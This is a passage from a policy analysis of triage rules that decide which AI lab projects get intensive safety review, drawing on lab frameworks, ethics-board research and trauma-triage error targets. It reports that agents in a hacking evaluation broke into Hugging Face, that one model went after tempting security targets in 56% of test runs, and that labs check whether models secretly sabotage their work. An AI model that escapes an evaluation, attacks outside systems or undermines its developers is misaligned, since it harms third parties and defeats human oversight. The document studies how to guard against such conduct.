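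If OpenAI's rule had required confirmation, Astra would have run under the older controls for another 25 days. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May, reports that the company had already treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The framework also explains that this approach suits a first check because some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A triage rule that required proof would have to wait for the slow, expert-led work that intensive review is supposed to organize.

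This interpretation becomes more burdensome as models improve, because the lab can rule out less and less. Anthropic had that problem with its threshold for automated AI research.

### How Anthropic replaced a threshold with a comparison

Anthropic's policy once relied partly on numerical triggers. The October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic found that this led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

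Numbers like these are crude. A new training method can produce a dangerous ability well before effective compute has quadrupled, and a bigger model may turn out to be harmless. But people can check whether a numerical trigger has been met. When the company extended the interval, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, a delay it could identify only because the trigger was fairly precise.

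The threshold for AI research was much harder to apply. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

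When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. These reports assess whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work. Because of that commitment, Anthropic published one for its next model, Opus 4.6, even though it had found that the model was below the threshold.

This change gave staff an easier question to answer, because they can run two models on the same tests and compare the results. They may still argue about whether a model is "clearly" better, but they don't have to agree on what it would take to automate a researcher's job. The baseline is also fixed, so a series of small updates cannot add up to a large improvement without meeting the trigger. Once every new model exceeds Opus 4.5, however, the trigger will no longer distinguish between them. A company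 that launches a few frontier models a year can tolerate this, but a lab that applied the same idea to hundreds of workloads would have to raise the baseline each time reviewers finished examining a stronger model.

Anthropic has kept trying to define the threshold. The current definition has two routes: models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because of automation. The company revised the acceleration test twice in 2026. In April it clarified that "double the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If a normal year multiplied effective compute by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall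 pace unchanged. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Anthropic's own specialists had to revise the test twice, a triage reviewer could hardly apply it to a short project description.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, relies more on comparisons. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal model that the company determines could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are automated research and serious misbehavior by a model in a high-stakes setting. At a minimum, the report must include internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This minimum depends mainly on how staff use a model, which the company can check in its own records, but the policy does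 not define "large-scale."

If Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it has to publish an analysis of the new model without waiting for its next report. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model meets this description, so a slow determination postpones the deadline. A lab adapting this clause for triage could count the 30 days from the model's first internal use, which its systems log automatically. It would also have to require the review before the risky work starts, since Anthropic's clauses govern when the company publishes an analysis and not when a project may begin.

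The trigger for intensive review should be something two people could look up and agree on, leaving the difficult question for the review itself. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders, follows a similar order. It starts with an easy check of general capability, then sets thresholds for specific hazards. The first check will flag some harmless models, but the developer doesn't need to know in advance which hazard to look for.

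### Rules from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the European Union

Google DeepMind also uses capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. It sets alert thresholds on its tests to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Like the "we cannot rule it out" standard, this allows staff to act before a capability is confirmed, but it is easier to check because they choose the alert score before they see the results. Version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 22, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). It extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that might automate AI research.

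Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires staff to report a project for additional review under the Sensitive Uses process if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Any one of these is a hard trigger. The process can catch a weak model with a high-stakes use, such as simple software that helps decide who gets bail, which a capability threshold would miss. It fits research less well because a training run has no users yet, and the team may be unable to foresee what people will do with the result.

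The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead describes models that need less scrutiny. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it compares well with a reference model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other change that could foreseeably increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip requirements such as independent external evaluation. METR (2025) gives the comparison its own section in a sample safety framework that draws mainly on the code.

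This is a good template for the light track, because the team has to show that its project resembles something reviewers have already examined. But the comparison is only as good as its benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark, so if a lab used Astra as its reference, a far more dangerous successor would get the same score and pass that part of the comparison. The lab would need harder tests, or a rule that a benchmark no longer counts once the reference model gets a perfect score.

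### Candidate criteria for a lab

The seven features below seem worth using as triggers. Staff can check each one on a form or in the lab's own systems. The numbers are starting guesses that a lab should adjust.

| Feature | Possible trigger | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model is untested, or outscores every model that has had an intensive review | Incident and test results |
| Access to tools and networks | The model can execute code and can reach the internet or a shared internal service | Incident |
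| Autonomy | The model works for more than eight hours without a person approving any step | One company's experience |
| Removed safeguards | The team uses a helpful-only model, or turns off filters or monitoring | Test results |
| Hazardous subject | The work involves hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or teaching a model to deceive | Incident for hacking, argument for the rest |
| Irreversibility | Nobody could undo the result within a day | Argument |
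| Novelty | No intensive review has covered this combination of model, task and tools | One company's experience |

The case for using capability and access as triggers for intensive review rests on the events of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed both the skill to attack it and a way to reach it. After its emergency stop, OpenAI required controls to prevent a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet by itself.

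However, capability is a poor predictor of how a model will behave. After the incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation where the break-in had happened, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. A trigger based only on capability would have selected Astra for intensive review and might have missed Sol.

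OpenAI ran those tests without its usual cyber safeguards, so they are also relevant to whether removing safeguards should trigger intensive review. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, the company believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. That is fairly direct support for escalating projects that turn safeguards off. But it is the company's own assessment after the event, and OpenAI gave no comparable rate for Sol with safeguards on, so nobody can calculate from these figures how much the safeguards help. Escalating every project that removes safeguards will also catch a good deal of legitimate safety testing.

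The evidence on autonomy comes from the internal model that OpenAI trained for long tasks and then took down for further testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from those failures and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. This supports some kind of time limit but doesn't show where to set it. A model could do serious damage in ten minutes, while another could work safely for a week.

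The same episode is the best evidence for using novelty as a trigger, since the lab's tests reflected problems it had met before. But novelty is the easiest of the seven features to claim or deny, because every project is new in some respect. A lab can make it checkable by counting a project as new only if its records show no earlier intensive review of the same combination of model, task and tools. When a lab first adopts this rule, the records will be empty and every project will count as new, so it would have to start by reviewing a few common combinations.

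The evidence for using hazardous subject matter as a trigger is uneven. The July break-in grew out of a hacking evaluation, and OpenAI now applies its strictest security requirements to all cyber-related workloads, even those that don't involve Astra. The case for including biology rests mainly on the size of the possible harm. According to OpenAI's framework, a new pathogen could kill millions of people, and society would have few safeguards against it. A lab shouldn't wait for an incident before it accepts that argument. A subject-based trigger can also catch a dangerous small, specialized model that would never reach a general capability threshold.

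Irreversible projects should trigger intensive review on even less evidence of harm. A lab that releases a model's weights and then discovers a dangerous ability cannot recall the copies, but it could switch off an internal service that gave staff the same model. Reviewers should therefore examine the release more closely even if they think harm is equally likely in both cases. Most research projects would pass this test easily because the team can delete their results.

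All of this evidence comes from projects where something went wrong or where testers were looking for problems. It shows that a feature can contribute to harm, but not how much the feature raises the odds, because estimating that also requires a count of the projects that had the feature and caused no problems. A lab can eventually get this count from its register of workloads. Until then, it has more reason to trust that these features raise risk than to trust any particular number in the criteria.

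Some features should trigger review only in combination. At a frontier lab, ordinary programming may involve the strongest model and a tool that executes code, so a trigger on either one would escalate much of the company's daily work. The lab could escalate a project with an untested or record-setting model if the model can also reach the internet or shared services, or if it works unsupervised for a long time. Dangerous biology or the release of model weights should be enough on its own to trigger review. If a team leaves an answer blank or writes that it doesn't know, the lab should treat the feature as present, because a team that can't say whether its agent can reach the internet hasn't checked.

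## Where to set the cutoff between light and intensive review

A lab can set most triggers to escalate more projects or fewer. If it escalated agents that work unsupervised for more than two hours instead of eight, reviewers would see more of the dangerous projects but also spend more time on harmless ones. The best setting depends on how the time and money a review takes compare with the harm it is likely to prevent.

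### The cutoff formula

Suppose a project has probability p of containing a serious problem, which will cause a loss L if nobody catches it. The expected loss is pL on the light track. Intensive review costs C, including the reviewers' time and the delay to the project, and prevents a share r of the loss, so the expected total is C + pL(1 − r).

The lab should escalate the project if this total is lower than pL. Subtracting pL(1 − r) from both sides leaves the condition

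p × L × r > C

and dividing by rL gives the cutoff probability, p*:

p* = C / (rL)

If the light track includes a check of its own, C and r stand for what intensive review adds to that check.

Suppose three reviewers spend a week on a project at $10,000 each, and the week's delay costs another $70,000, so C is $100,000. If the problem would cost $20 million and review would prevent half of that loss, p* is 1%. If the loss were $200 million, p* would be 0.1%. For a tool that summarizes meeting notes, with a worst plausible loss of $100,000, p* would be 2. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so intensive review would not be worth its cost even if the lab were certain that something would go wrong.

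A cheaper review lowers the cutoff. If a $10,000 check by one specialist for a single known danger still prevented half of a $20 million loss, it would be worthwhile at a 0.1% probability of that loss. Limited IRB review is similarly narrow, looking only at privacy protections.

### Why a lab cannot apply the formula mechanically

For frontier AI work, nobody knows p or L well enough to calculate the answer for each project. Even after 500 similar projects without a serious accident, the true accident rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, three times the cutoff for a loss of $100 million.

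The size of the loss is even less certain. With the example's other figures unchanged, the cutoff is 2% for a loss of $10 million, which is roughly what OpenAI probably spent on compute to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. For a loss of $200 billion, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, the cutoff is one in a million. No reviewer can tell from a short project description whether the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand or one in ten million.

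Review may also prevent less harm than its designers assume. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But when a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews did not address ways to reduce that risk, and half did not compare risks with benefits. These figures describe what boards discussed rather than how much harm they prevented, but they are a reason to doubt that r is close to 1.

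The people who know a project best also want it to start. If the form asked them for p, an optimistic team could write 0.1% instead of 1%, and reviewers would struggle to show that the lower figure was wrong. Reviewers cannot estimate p themselves without doing much of the review. *Streamlining Ethical Review* (Millum and Menikoff, 2010) describes the same problem at ethics boards, which should concentrate on the protocols most likely to raise ethical issues but need a way to find them without reading every protocol in full. It recommends relying on the categories in the regulations.

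The formula is more useful in reverse, with the lab working out p* for a kind of project and then asking whether reviewers could confidently rule out a probability that high. For an agent with internet access and a possible loss of $1 billion, p* is one in 5,000. After July 2026, few reviewers could rule out odds that high, so the lab should escalate such agents as a class. It needs this calculation only when it sets or revises its triggers, and staff can then classify projects by the triggers alone.

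### Two rules for 200 projects

Suppose a lab starts 200 projects a year, and 10 have a serious problem and so need intensive review. A triage rule's sensitivity is the share of these 10 that it escalates. Its specificity is the share of the other 190 that it leaves on the light track. The lab is choosing between a broad rule and a narrow one. As before, a review costs $100,000 and prevents half the loss.

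| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Dangerous projects escalated | 9 | 7 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless projects escalated | 38 | 9.5 |
| Total intensive reviews | 47 | 16.5 |
| Total cost if each problem costs $1 million | $10.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Total cost if each problem costs $20 million | $114.7 million | $131.7 million |

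For example, if each problem costs $1 million, the broad rule's 47 reviews cost $4.7 million. The problem project it misses costs another $1 million. The nine that are reviewed still cost $500,000 each, or $4.5 million in total, because review prevents only half the harm.

The broad rule is cheaper than the narrow rule only when the loss exceeds about $3 million. It would add 30.5 projects to the narrow rule's list, of which two, or 6.6%, are dangerous. Reviewing the added projects is worthwhile at a loss of $20 million, where the cutoff p* is 1%, but not at a loss of $1 million, where it is 20%.

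A lab considering a looser trigger should therefore look at the projects the change would add, because the average over all escalated projects can be misleading. Under the broad rule, reviewers find a dangerous project in 19% of the 47 reviews, which would look good enough if the cutoff were 10%. But the narrow rule would have escalated most of those dangerous projects anyway.

Both rules also send many harmless projects to intensive review. Under the broad rule, 38 of the 47 intensive reviews (81%) are of harmless projects. The rule classifies 80% of harmless projects correctly, but harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. Reviewers who find nothing wrong four times out of five may conclude that the triggers are badly designed, even if the lab chose them well.

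If each problem would cost $200 million, reviewing all 200 projects intensively would be cheapest by this calculation. Of the 153 projects that the broad rule leaves on the light track, one is dangerous. That is about 0.7%, which is above p*, at 0.1%. However, the calculation assumes that the two-hundredth review of the year costs no more than the first.

### How overload makes review less safe

A queue forms even when reviewers have enough time for every project, because projects arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than expected. The simplest standard model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which a single review panel takes projects in order of arrival. Projects arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average, following an exponential distribution.

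Let ρ (rho) be the load, meaning the share of the panel's time that reviews occupy. In this model, the probability that exactly n projects are waiting or under review is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which works out to an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) projects. A new arrival has to wait for all of them. Each takes one average review time to finish, and with exponential review times this is true even of the review already under way. So the average wait before a review begins is

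wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average review time

At 80% load, a project waits 4 times as long as a review takes. At 95% load, it waits 19 times as long, and at 100% the backlog grows without limit. Real panels differ from the model. Waits would be half as long if every review took exactly the same time, and longer if there were a rush of submissions before a launch. In both cases, waits still rise steeply as the load approaches 100%.

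Suppose the lab with 200 projects has one panel, which can complete 50 one-week reviews a year. Under the narrow rule, reviews fill 33% of the panel's time and a project waits about half a week. Under the broad rule, they fill 94% and the average wait is almost 16 weeks. At $70,000 per week of delay, each review under the broad rule costs about $1.2 million instead of $100,000. For problems that cost $20 million each, this raises the broad rule's total from $115 million to about $166 million, while the narrow rule's total barely changes, at $132 million. A lab that ignored the queue would therefore choose the broad rule, even though the narrow rule costs less.

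But the lab would do better to hire a second panel than to adopt the narrow rule. Three more reviewers would cost $1.5 million a year, cut the average wait under the broad rule to about two days, and bring the total down to about $117 million. If serious problems are expensive, it is well worth paying for review panels that are sometimes idle.

Delay also affects safety directly when a project is already running. Some projects are sent to intensive review mid-run because of an alert or a new finding, and unless the lab pauses them, they may continue for months before a reviewer looks at them. Staff who expect a 16-week wait also have a strong reason to describe their next project as routine.

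Reviewers may try to clear a backlog by working faster. If they did this under the broad rule and r fell from 50% to 40%, the nine dangerous projects they reviewed would together lose another $18 million. This would cancel most of the $20 million that the lab gained by catching two more dangerous projects than the narrow rule does. Millum and Menikoff make the same argument about ethics boards, where time spent on one protocol leaves less for others.

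A lab can reduce the harm from a queue by reviewing the most worrying projects first. Harmless projects at the back would then wait even longer, so this doesn't solve the problem of needless escalation.

### How much ethics boards delay and over-review

Many ethics boards record their review times, so they are a good place to look for the delays that over-review causes. At ten large boards in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reviews of 277 randomly sampled protocols took 112 days on average, nearly twice the 60 days that an expert panel had set as a goal. Expedited reviews were 44 days faster than full-board reviews, but exempt reviews, the lightest level, were not significantly faster than full-board reviews.

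The exempt projects were slow because a separate research and development committee also had to approve them. Excluding the time that committee took, exempt reviews were 21 days faster than full-board ones. An AI lab could create the same delay if it gave a project light safety review but still required the usual security, legal and privacy approvals, each with its own queue. It should measure the time from submission to permission to start, because that is the delay the team experiences.

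Review times differed more between boards than between levels of review. After adjustment for the level of review, the slowest of the ten boards took about 100 days longer than the fastest. Some of the delay therefore comes from how a board works, so moving the cutoff would not remove it.

Recent figures from individual universities are lower. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) shows that in the third quarter of 2026 the board finished three-quarters of its full-board reviews within 41 days, three-quarters of its expedited reviews within 11 and three-quarters of its exempt reviews within 17. Here too, exempt projects took longer than expedited ones. At UT Southwestern, a medical center in Dallas, stricter levels of review took longer, as expected. Between December 2023 and December 2024, its monthly medians ranged from 9 to 25 days for exempt studies, 24 to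 51 for expedited and 38 to 85 for full-board. Both institutions publish their times, and slower ones may be less inclined to do so.

Reviewing a project that someone has already cleared is an especially wasteful kind of over-review. *Exempting low-risk health and medical research from ethics reviews* (Scott, Kolstoe and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of medical students that its home institution had exempted, but that then had to go through another 84 boards at other US medical schools. This took more than 50 person-months and cost $120,000, or about $1,400 per board. In a second case, 15 sites sent a minimal-risk health services study to the full board and two expedited it, at a cost of $170,000 over 27 months.

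After dozens of boards have examined the same low-risk survey, the share of the loss that one more review would prevent (r in the formula) must be close to zero, so even $1,400 per board is hard to justify. An AI lab would have the same problem if five teams used one approved workload and each had to take it through intensive review.

Boards also often review research more rigorously than the rules require. According to a 1998 report cited by Millum and Menikoff, between 25% and 77% of US boards did this for each category of exempt or expedited research. The report is old, and the 2018 revision of the Common Rule changed the categories. But Millum and Menikoff knew of no data that contradicted it in 2010, when Menikoff worked for OHRP, the office that oversees the boards.

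They suggest that some boards do not know about the lighter options and that others fear the penalty for misusing them, since the government can suspend all of an institution's federally funded research. Under-review can therefore do serious harm to an institution, while much of the harm from over-review falls on researchers and future patients. If an AI lab blamed its reviewers for accidents and never for delays, they would have the same incentive to over-review, though pressure to launch products could easily push them toward under-review.

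The lighter options can save time when boards use them. According to Scott and colleagues, the UK's proportionate review cut review times for eligible projects by a third. They also found that the four countries they compared set the cutoff in very different places. The Netherlands, which had the broadest exemptions, exempts a trial that randomly assigns hospital patients to one of two mattresses from ethics review. It also exempts a study that collects a single urine sample from each participant, but not one that collects repeated samples over several weeks, because participants would then have to follow a rule of behavior. The other three countries had no exemption for randomized trials.

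### What happened when the United States moved its cutoff

The 2018 revision of the Common Rule is a rare example of a whole country sending more work to lighter review. Min-Fu Tsan analyzed data from more than 100 Veterans Affairs research facilities between 2016 and 2024. Kusterbeck reports that the number of exempt studies rose by 259% and the number of protocols that needed continuing review fell by 44%.

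Tsan also examined five measures of how well the facilities protected participants. Serious, unanticipated harms related to research did not change, and neither did the number of studies conducted without a board's approval. The other three got worse. Researchers more often continued their research after a board's approval had lapsed, and more often failed to obtain participants' informed consent or their permission to use health information.

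This suggests that much of the boards' earlier review prevented no serious injuries, as critics of over-review would expect. But serious injuries are rare, so a modest increase could easily go unnoticed. The consent failures matter in themselves, and they might also mean that researchers become less careful when they hear from the board less often. Tsan's comparison cannot establish that causal link, because the pandemic and other changes happened in the same period and it had no control group of similar facilities that kept the old rules.

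A lab that loosens its triggers should expect the same difficulty in judging the result. It could follow Tsan in tracking minor failures as well as accidents, for example by recording how often teams exceed the permissions in their approved plans. Minor failures happen often enough to measure, and a rise in them could give the lab an early warning.

### The ethics creep criticism and the boards' reply

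Critics use "ethics creep" and "mission creep" to describe the expansion of ethics review into work that carries little risk. Overlawyered's *Great news someone is reining in the IRB* (2020) quotes an account of a University of Chicago pilot that aimed to reduce the burden of review without increasing the risk to participants. According to the account, well over 95% of the protocols that the university's social science boards received were exempt or expedited. On this view, the boards spent most of their effort on projects that could hardly hurt anyone, which reduced the amount of research.

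The think tank IFP found cases of review boards delaying important research by more than a year, and in one case by two and a half years. It attributes the delays to bureaucratic inertia rather than real ethical concerns. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common such delays are. IFP also argues that boards have little reason to improve because investigators are effectively stuck with their own institution's board. An AI lab's staff would be in the same position, since they can't take a project to another company's reviewers.

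Part of the explanation may be historical. The American Association of University Professors' *IRB Final Report* recounts that policy makers could have had a central office enforce the ethical standards for federally funded research, but chose local boards instead. Each board is thus close to its institution's researchers but also to its lawyers, and nobody is responsible for checking whether thousands of separate cautious decisions add up to a sensible policy.

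The boards' defenders accept some of this. *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit* quotes the view that the system will never be perfect but that each study needs independent review by people, "because who else is going to do it?" Researchers are poor judges of their own projects, so a study that looks harmless to its author may not be. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, note that many researchers strongly support the need for review and object only when it imposes burdens without adding protection.

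Local review can also catch risks that a distant board would miss. In *Costs and inconsistencies in US IRB review of low-risk medical education research*, Kano, Getrich and colleagues studied the survey that went to 84 boards and concluded that review of such research needs streamlining. But they call local review essential for research on identifiable communities that are especially vulnerable to social or economic harm. Some mission creep may also reflect higher ethical standards, according to the Chicago account.

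The disagreement is mostly about how much harm the additional reviews prevent, and the evidence on this is far weaker than the evidence on their cost. When no harm follows a review, it is hard to tell whether any would have occurred without it. The critics' case is strongest for anonymous surveys and repeated reviews, where both the possible harm and the share of it that another review would prevent are small. Many projects at a frontier lab are similar, such as internal tools that are built on a released model and have no access to anything sensitive. An agent that could break into other companies' systems could do so much more harm that the boards' record on surveys is almost no guide to the value of reviewing it.

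### Error targets in emergency medicine

Emergency medicine has more explicit limits on how many mistakes are acceptable than research ethics does. Paramedics who reach an injured person have to decide quickly whether to drive to a specialized trauma center or an ordinary hospital. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) defines under-triage as the percentage of seriously injured patients who end up at ordinary hospitals. Over-triage is the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries who go to trauma centers unnecessarily. US trauma systems aim for at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage.

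The targets differ because missing a serious injury does more harm than sending a minor one to a trauma center. In one major study that Newgard and colleagues cite, seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in the hospital if they were treated at a top-level trauma center. AI labs lack this kind of evidence on r. Sending someone with a broken wrist to a trauma center wastes resources but rarely kills anyone, though the risk may rise once the center is full.

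In practice, under-triage is far above its target, while over-triage stays within its limit.

| | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| US targets | at most 5% | at most 35% |
| Range in a systematic review | 14–34% | 12–31% |
| Ontario, 2009–2020 | 63.5% | 12.3% |

Newgard and colleagues give the ranges in the middle row. The Ontario figures come from a study of 281,268 injured adults by Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*. Distance may explain some of Ontario's under-triage, since the province is larger than Texas and had only nine designated adult trauma hospitals. But the general pattern also appears outside Canada. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* notes that Dutch authorities allow 10% under-triage, and that no region-wide trauma system meets either country's limit while keeping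 over-triage acceptable.

The choice of denominator can make the same performance look good or bad. In Ontario, only 12.3% of patients with minor injuries went to trauma centers, but they made up 52.9% of the patients who arrived there directly. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California, where staff sort patients by urgency on arrival. Staff under-triaged 3.3% of all visits, apparently meeting the 5% target, but they gave a suitably urgent rating to only 65.9% of the patients who needed an intervention to stabilize them. In the example of 200 projects, an AI lab could likewise report that it misclassified only 1% of them even if it missed two of the ten dangerous ones.

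A lab that adopted the trauma targets for its 200 projects would escalate 9.5 of the 10 dangerous ones and 66.5 of the harmless ones, for a total of 76 intensive reviews. One panel can complete only 50, so the lab would need two. They would be busy 76% of the time, and a project would wait about ten days. The lab should therefore choose its error targets before it decides how many reviewers to hire. If it starts from the number of reviewers it already has, its hiring budget will in effect determine how many dangerous projects it misses.

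With only ten dangerous projects a year, a single miss is 10% under-triage, so the lab would need many years of data to know whether it was meeting a 5% target. Over-triage is much quicker to measure, because reviewers can record after each intensive review whether the project needed it. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centers to review a similar decision, whether to call in the trauma team for a patient, and to monitor the rates of both errors.

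The lab would have to keep measuring after finding a good cutoff. Tillmann and colleagues found that the under-triage rate fell by 15.2% immediately after Ontario introduced new triage criteria, but then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. At that pace, the whole improvement would disappear in about seven years.

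## Why reviewers classify the same project differently, and what reduces it

A project's classification can depend on who applies the triage rule, although the calculations for setting a cutoff assume that the rule gives each project only one. Suppose a lab has three review teams, and a research group asks to let an untested model run code over a weekend. If one team would send the project to intensive review and the other two would leave it on the light track, then with teams assigned at random, the project has a one in three chance of intensive review.

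Ethics boards offer good evidence on this problem, because a study run at many hospitals has often needed approval from each hospital's board. The boards read the same protocol, usually under the same national rules, so researchers can compare their decisions.

### What boards did with identical studies

In 1982, Goldman and Katz reported on an experiment in which they sent three protocols to 32 review boards at major US universities with medical colleges. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Twenty-two boards took part, and their judgments varied, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but did not find the same deficiencies in them.

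Most later comparisons come from research teams that needed many approvals for a real study. In 2006, Green and colleagues described an observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centers. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review. The law professor Robertson quotes their results in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*. Ten boards expedited the study and 31 required full-board review. One exempted it, although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took 4,680 hours of staff time, or about 109 hours per site.

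Robertson also quotes a 2003 article by McWilliams and colleagues, who took a genetic study to 31 boards. The boards rated its risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven expedited it and 24 reviewed it in full. The number of consent forms they asked for ranged from one to four.

Larson and colleagues (2004) compared how 68 hospitals handled a study that surveyed intensive-care nurses and used existing patient records. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that 14 hospitals considered the study exempt and 12 required full-board review. Most of the others gave it expedited review, which Larson's team believed was the right level under the federal criteria.

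Smaller studies show the same pattern. Sarpel, Hopkins and colleagues (2013), in *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*, submitted a trial of online surgery lessons to seven boards, and cite a similar trial that Dyrbye and colleagues submitted to six. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study in which nurses at 14 hospitals noted everyday failures on pocket cards. Thirteen of the hospitals had their own board review it. The last column of the table, calculated from the counts, gives the chance that two boards picked at random from the same study chose the same outcome.

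| Study | Boards | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Chance that two boards agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | 43 | 1 | 10 | 31 (and 1 rejection) | 56% |
| McWilliams and colleagues | 31 | 0 | 7 | 24 | 64% |
| Patel and colleagues | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 72% |
| Sarpel and colleagues | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| Dyrbye and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 47% |

These figures probably overstate how much boards disagree in general, because a team whose forty applications all went smoothly has little reason to publish an article about them. The studies in the table also predate the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, which changed the exempt categories. Still, they all concerned research that boards should find fairly easy to classify, and none involved an experimental drug.

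In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) examined the approval records of a study of traumatic brain injury at 66 centers in 18 countries. The study's designers considered it observational, meaning researchers would record what happened to patients without changing their treatment. Fourteen countries agreed. France and Hungary classified it as interventional, Serbia as both, and the Netherlands as observational with diagnostic interventions. Several boards asked about the study's brain scans and blood samples, but no board rejected it.

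### How much error the disagreement implies

If the rules allow only one correct level of review for each study, the number of boards that were wrong is smallest when the most common choice was correct. In that case, 7 of 31 boards (23%) were wrong about the genetic study and 12 of 43 (28%) were wrong about the Veterans Affairs study.

The true number could be much higher, because the largest group can be wrong too. If Green and colleagues were right that their study belonged in expedited review, 33 of the 43 boards (77%) put it at the wrong level. A lab that settled such disagreements by majority vote would have sent the study to the full board.

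But the Common Rule sometimes permits more than one level of review. Boards may either expedite a qualifying study or review it in full, so the 31 boards that chose full review complied with the rule, though they may have wasted time. The board that exempted the study violated the rule if the team's reading was correct. In the European case, the categories themselves differ because each country has its own research law, so France and Finland could both have classified the brain injury study correctly.

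The stricter boards also did not necessarily protect people better. Twelve of the Veterans Affairs boards asked Green's team for changes that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, cite reviews by Edwards and colleagues (2007) and by Abbott and Grady (2011), among other work, for the finding that committees are relatively consistent in their final opinions but often give different reasons. The differing reasons matter more for triage than for a researcher who only wants to know whether a study can start, because a reviewer who escalates a project for the wrong reason may send it to specialists who then look for the wrong danger.

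Abbott and Grady found 43 empirical studies of US boards, none of which evaluated whether the boards were effective. Nobody can tell from this literature, then, whether participants were safer at the 31 centers that used full-board review than at the 10 that used expedited review. The studies show that the level of review depends heavily on the reviewer, but not which reviewers a lab should copy.

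### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A lab can test how consistent its reviewers are by having two of them classify the same projects independently. The obvious measure is the share of projects on which they agree, but that share can be high even when their judgments are barely related. Suppose two reviewers classify 100 projects as follows.

| | Reviewer B escalates | Reviewer B chooses light track |
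|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A escalates | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer A chooses light track | 10 | 70 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 projects, but they would agree on about 68 if each chose which projects to escalate at random. Each escalates 20, so both would escalate a given project 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would leave it on the light track 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers improve on chance, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

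κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It is low despite the 80% agreement rate because the reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 30 projects that at least one of them wanted to escalate.

Kappa also depends on how common escalation is. If each reviewer escalated half of the projects and they still agreed on 80% overall, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. A lab therefore shouldn't compare the kappa of a team that handles risky cyber research with that of a team that mostly sees office tools.

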